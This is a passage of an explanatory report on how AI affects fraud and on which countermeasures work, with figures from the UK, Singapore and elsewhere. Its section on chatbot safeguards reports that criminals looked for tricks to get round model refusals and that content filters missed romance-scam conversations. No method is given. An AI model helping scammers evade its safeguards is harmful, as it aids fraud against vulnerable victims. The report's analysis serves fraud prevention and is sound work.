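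If AI mainly cuts costs, the best targets for prevention are the steps it doesn't make much cheaper, such as buying ads, getting phone numbers and cashing out. If AI also makes scams more convincing, people can't protect themselves by looking for bad grammar or listening for a familiar voice. They need ways to check who is contacting them that don't depend on how convincing that person seems.

### Making banks pay

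Since October 2024, British banks and other payment firms have had to refund most customers whom scammers trick into sending money to another UK account, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, which gives receiving firms a new reason to look for money mules among their customers.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), covers the rule's first year. In an authorised push payment (APP) scam, the victim makes the transfer himself. Monthly losses were about 21% lower than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims.

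The five firms that had received the most scam money, relative to all the payments they received, cut that share by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest shares cut theirs by 23% at most. This would fit with the rule having worked, because the worst firms had the most to lose. But unusually bad figures often improve anyway, and the rule applied to every firm at once, so there was no comparison group.

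Some of the fraud may have moved elsewhere. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad, where losses rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, where they rose from about £59 million to £153 million. If the rule caused the entire rise in losses on payments abroad, its yearly net benefit could be between −£4 million and £8 million, even after Frontier Economics adds £18 million for scams that victims haven't yet reported. The evaluators still think the benefits probably exceed the costs, because fraud would have grown without the rule, partly because of AI. That is plausible, but they couldn't measure how much it would have grown.

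The evaluation also reveals little about investment scams, because victims may take 18 months on average to report them. These scams often involve long conversations, where AI can save the most labour.

Guaranteed refunds could make people careless. Frontier Economics found no sign of this, but only 24% of consumers knew about the rule in January 2025, so most had no reason to change their behaviour. Firms rejected 3% of claims in the first 18 months because the customer hadn't taken enough care (PSR, 2026). PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation on the policy for December 2026.

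### Mules, text messages and compounds

Since October 2025, Singapore has restricted known money mules' access to services that scammers exploit. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) counts 1,423 mules under restriction by the end of June, along with 1,439 people who had supplied phone lines. In a separate trial, the police gave banks the details of known scam accounts, and for each one the banks found at least one more that nobody had reported. The trial shows that sharing data exposes more accounts, but it doesn't show how quickly gangs replace them.

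Singapore has also made it harder to fake the sender of a text message. All government agencies now send texts under a single name, "gov.sg". They have sent 360 million, and the police know of no scam text that came from that name. Such a system stops the old trick of borrowing a trusted sender's name, however well a chatbot writes the message. But scammers can use other channels, and the police describe fake courier messages sent through Apple's iMessage from random email addresses or foreign numbers.

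Police usually report the results of operations against scam networks as arrests and seizures, which don't show how much fraud the operations prevented. In one operation in the first half of 2026, ten Asian and North American jurisdictions arrested 3,000 people and seized about S$207 million from more than 101,000 bank accounts. That is only about S$2,000 per account on average, which suggests that gangs spread their money widely or move it on quickly.

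Raids on scam compounds make most sense while scams need many workers in one place. Gressel and colleagues point out that language models can expand a scam without the physical footprint that exposes it to raids. So if AI becomes cheap enough to replace the workers, raids will catch fewer scammers, even if chatbots are no more persuasive than people. For now, thousands of trafficked people remain in the compounds, and freeing them is worth doing whatever its effect on fraud. Gressel and colleagues urge governments to give them legal immunity and treat them as victims.

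### Checking who buys the ads

An identity check makes it harder for a scammer to return after a ban, because they need a new identity as well as a new email address. When the Reuters journalist tried to place his fake investment ads, Taiwan and Singapore were off limits because they require advertiser verification, according to Taipei Times (2025).

Estimates of the effect of verification differ widely. According to Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), Taiwan's digital ministry reports that investment scam ads fell by 96% over a year and ads that impersonate someone fell by 94%, while the largest fall in Meta's own tests was 29%. But the ministry's figures reflect several measures at once, including an AI system that scans ads and a website where citizens can report them, so Meta's figure is the better guide to the effect of verification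 alone.

Counts of scam ads can also mislead. In Japan, Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people most often used to find scam ads in the company's public ad library. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams they found. Meta says this removed the ads from its platforms too. Even so, a regulator who relied on those searches would see a faster drop in scam ads than ordinary users saw.

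Verifying advertisers everywhere would stop blocked ads from reappearing in other countries. Meta estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion to implement and up to 4.8% of revenue, or almost $8 billion a year at 2024 levels. Meta chose to verify all advertisers only where the law required it, though it has since set the higher target for verified revenue described earlier.

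AI could weaken these checks by generating false documents and faces. A check against an official register is harder to fool, because faking a document or face doesn't add a firm to the register, though a scammer can still pose as a registered firm. Codes that Singapore issued in August 2026 require the largest platforms to confirm that anyone advertising financial services has a licence. Google is extending a similar programme to 42 countries, according to PPC Land's *Google expands financial ad verification to 24 EU and EEA countries* (2026).

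In Britain, about 69% of these payment scams start on online platforms, but the refund rule makes only payment firms pay. Separate British rules on fraudulent ads won't be enforced until at least 2027, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*.

### Checking the caller instead of the voice

If a cloned voice can fool a parent, advice to listen carefully is dangerous, because a good clone will still sound right. Calling back on a known number works against an impostor whether he uses AI or relies on a bad phone line to disguise his voice. It doesn't help against romance-baiting, because the victim would be calling back the same invented person.

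Singapore's main banks now send a notification through their apps when they phone a customer. If no notification appears, the caller is probably not from the bank. Scams that began with a phone call fell by 49% in the first half of 2026 from the same period of 2025. But phone companies also blocked more than 70 million suspected scam calls in those six months, and over 1.3 million subscribers have blocked all calls from abroad. These figures don't show how much the notifications helped.

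The figures for particular scams are more revealing:

| Scam in Singapore | Cases, first half of 2025 | Cases, first half of 2026 | Losses, first half of 2025 | Losses, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caller poses as a friend | 1,052 | 353 | S$3.0m | S$0.8m |
| Impersonation on social media | 397 | 587 | S$2.2m | S$3.9m |
| Fake government official | 1,772 | 1,363 | S$132.9m | S$90.8m |
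| Phishing | 3,772 | 3,104 | S$30.0m | S$9.6m |
| Business email compromise | 156 | 262 | S$19.5m | S$57.3m |
| Investment | 2,692 | 2,256 | S$178.9m | S$169.8m |

Cases of callers posing as friends fell by two thirds, even though voice cloning should help these callers more than almost any other scammers. Impersonation on social media rose, and two thirds of those cases involved hijacked WhatsApp accounts, where the scammer writes from a friend's real account and doesn't need to imitate the friend's voice.

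Losses from business email compromise almost tripled. A few large thefts could explain this, but it may also be because many of Singapore's new controls protect individuals. A notification in a banking app does little to help a company that pays a false invoice. Companies can defend themselves by calling the supplier on a known number to confirm every change of bank details, which works against both forged emails and cloned voices.

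Total losses fell by 18% in this period, after an 18% fall in 2025 (Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*), and the police credit their own measures. So many controls changed at once that it is hard to say which worked. Still, losses fell while AI was getting cheaper and better, so better AI does not have to mean more fraud.

Stronger logins help with only some scams. In July 2026, Singapore introduced passkeys for its national digital identity. A passkey is a digital key, stored on the user's phone, that works only on the genuine website, so a fake site has no password to steal. But in 81% of the scams reported in Singapore, victims transferred the money themselves. A passkey doesn't prevent these transfers because the genuine customer is the one logging in.

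### How much can chatbot safeguards do?

AI companies train their models to refuse criminal requests and use filters to catch harmful text. Hughes and colleagues found "compelling evidence" that these safeguards make it harder for newcomers to use AI for crime on a large scale. From late 2024, forum users complained that tricks for getting around the safeguards had become hard to find and usually worked for a week at most. Many turned to older, slower and less capable models that they could run on their own computers. In 2026 the tricks were becoming more elaborate, which also suggests that the simple ones had stopped working.

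Gressel and colleagues found that the content filters they tested did not flag romance-baiting conversations.

The two findings are compatible. Safeguards can stop a beginner who asks for something recognisably criminal, but a scam worker may ask only for a warm reply to a lonely person, which is harmless in most conversations. Gressel and colleagues suggest analysing whole conversations for warning signs, such as sudden intimacy followed by talk of investments. AI companies can also look at what else an account is used for. OpenAI banned a scam centre, probably in Myanmar, that used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory places. Some of its workers also asked about the penalties for online fraud. These requests are much more revealing than a friendly message, though a gang can move them to another company's model.

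How much safeguards matter depends partly on which view is right. If scammers mainly want to save labour, they can download any model that writes fluently, so keeping them off the leading models raises their costs only a little. If they gain mainly from better persuasion, and the leading models persuade best, safeguards on those models protect victims more. The quiz experiment described earlier gives some support to the second possibility, since one model was clearly more persuasive than people and another was not.

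### AI as a defence

AI also makes detecting scams cheaper. Singapore's government uses it to analyse more than 600,000 websites a day, and the police disrupted over 52,200 scam sites in the first half of 2026, up from about 30,200 a year earlier. The increase could mean better detection, more scam sites or both.

Individuals can use AI to check a suspicious message. OpenAI has seen people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month. It estimates that people use ChatGPT this way up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams, but doesn't explain how it reached that figure. The estimate counts uses rather than results, so it can't show how often ChatGPT gave the wrong answer, or how many people would have paid a scammer without its advice.

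This kind of help reaches only people who are already suspicious. If AI makes scammers more convincing, fewer victims will think to ask. Banks and messaging apps could run checks automatically, but customers would learn to ignore the warnings if too many were false alarms.

### What works on either view

Bank liability, limits on money mules, checks on advertisers and independent ways to confirm a caller's identity all make sense whichever view is right. They either make a scam more expensive to run or stop it from making money, and none relies on the victim to judge how sincere a stranger sounds.

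But payment controls may have to improve a lot to keep up. Suppose AI doubled the number of victims, as BCG thinks it could, and controls cut losses by the 21% seen in Britain. Losses would still be 58% higher than before. To cancel out a doubling, controls would have to stop half the money. The five British firms with the worst records managed this for scam money arriving in their accounts, but Britain as a whole did not.

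More persuasive scammers would make it harder to protect victims who insist on paying. A bank's warning may not stop someone who has spent months falling in love with the scammer. Singapore's police can order banks to restrict such a person's accounts, and issued 18 of these orders in the first year they had this power.

People can also protect themselves in advance. About 589,000 bank customers in Singapore have locked away almost S$49 billion of their savings, an average of roughly S$83,000 each, to limit what they could lose if someone got into their online banking. A persuasive scammer could still talk a customer into unlocking the money, but the extra step gives the customer time to reconsider. Members of the national pension scheme can now name up to two people to receive copies of alerts about important transactions. That could help against romance-baiters, who try to keep victims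 from talking to anyone else.
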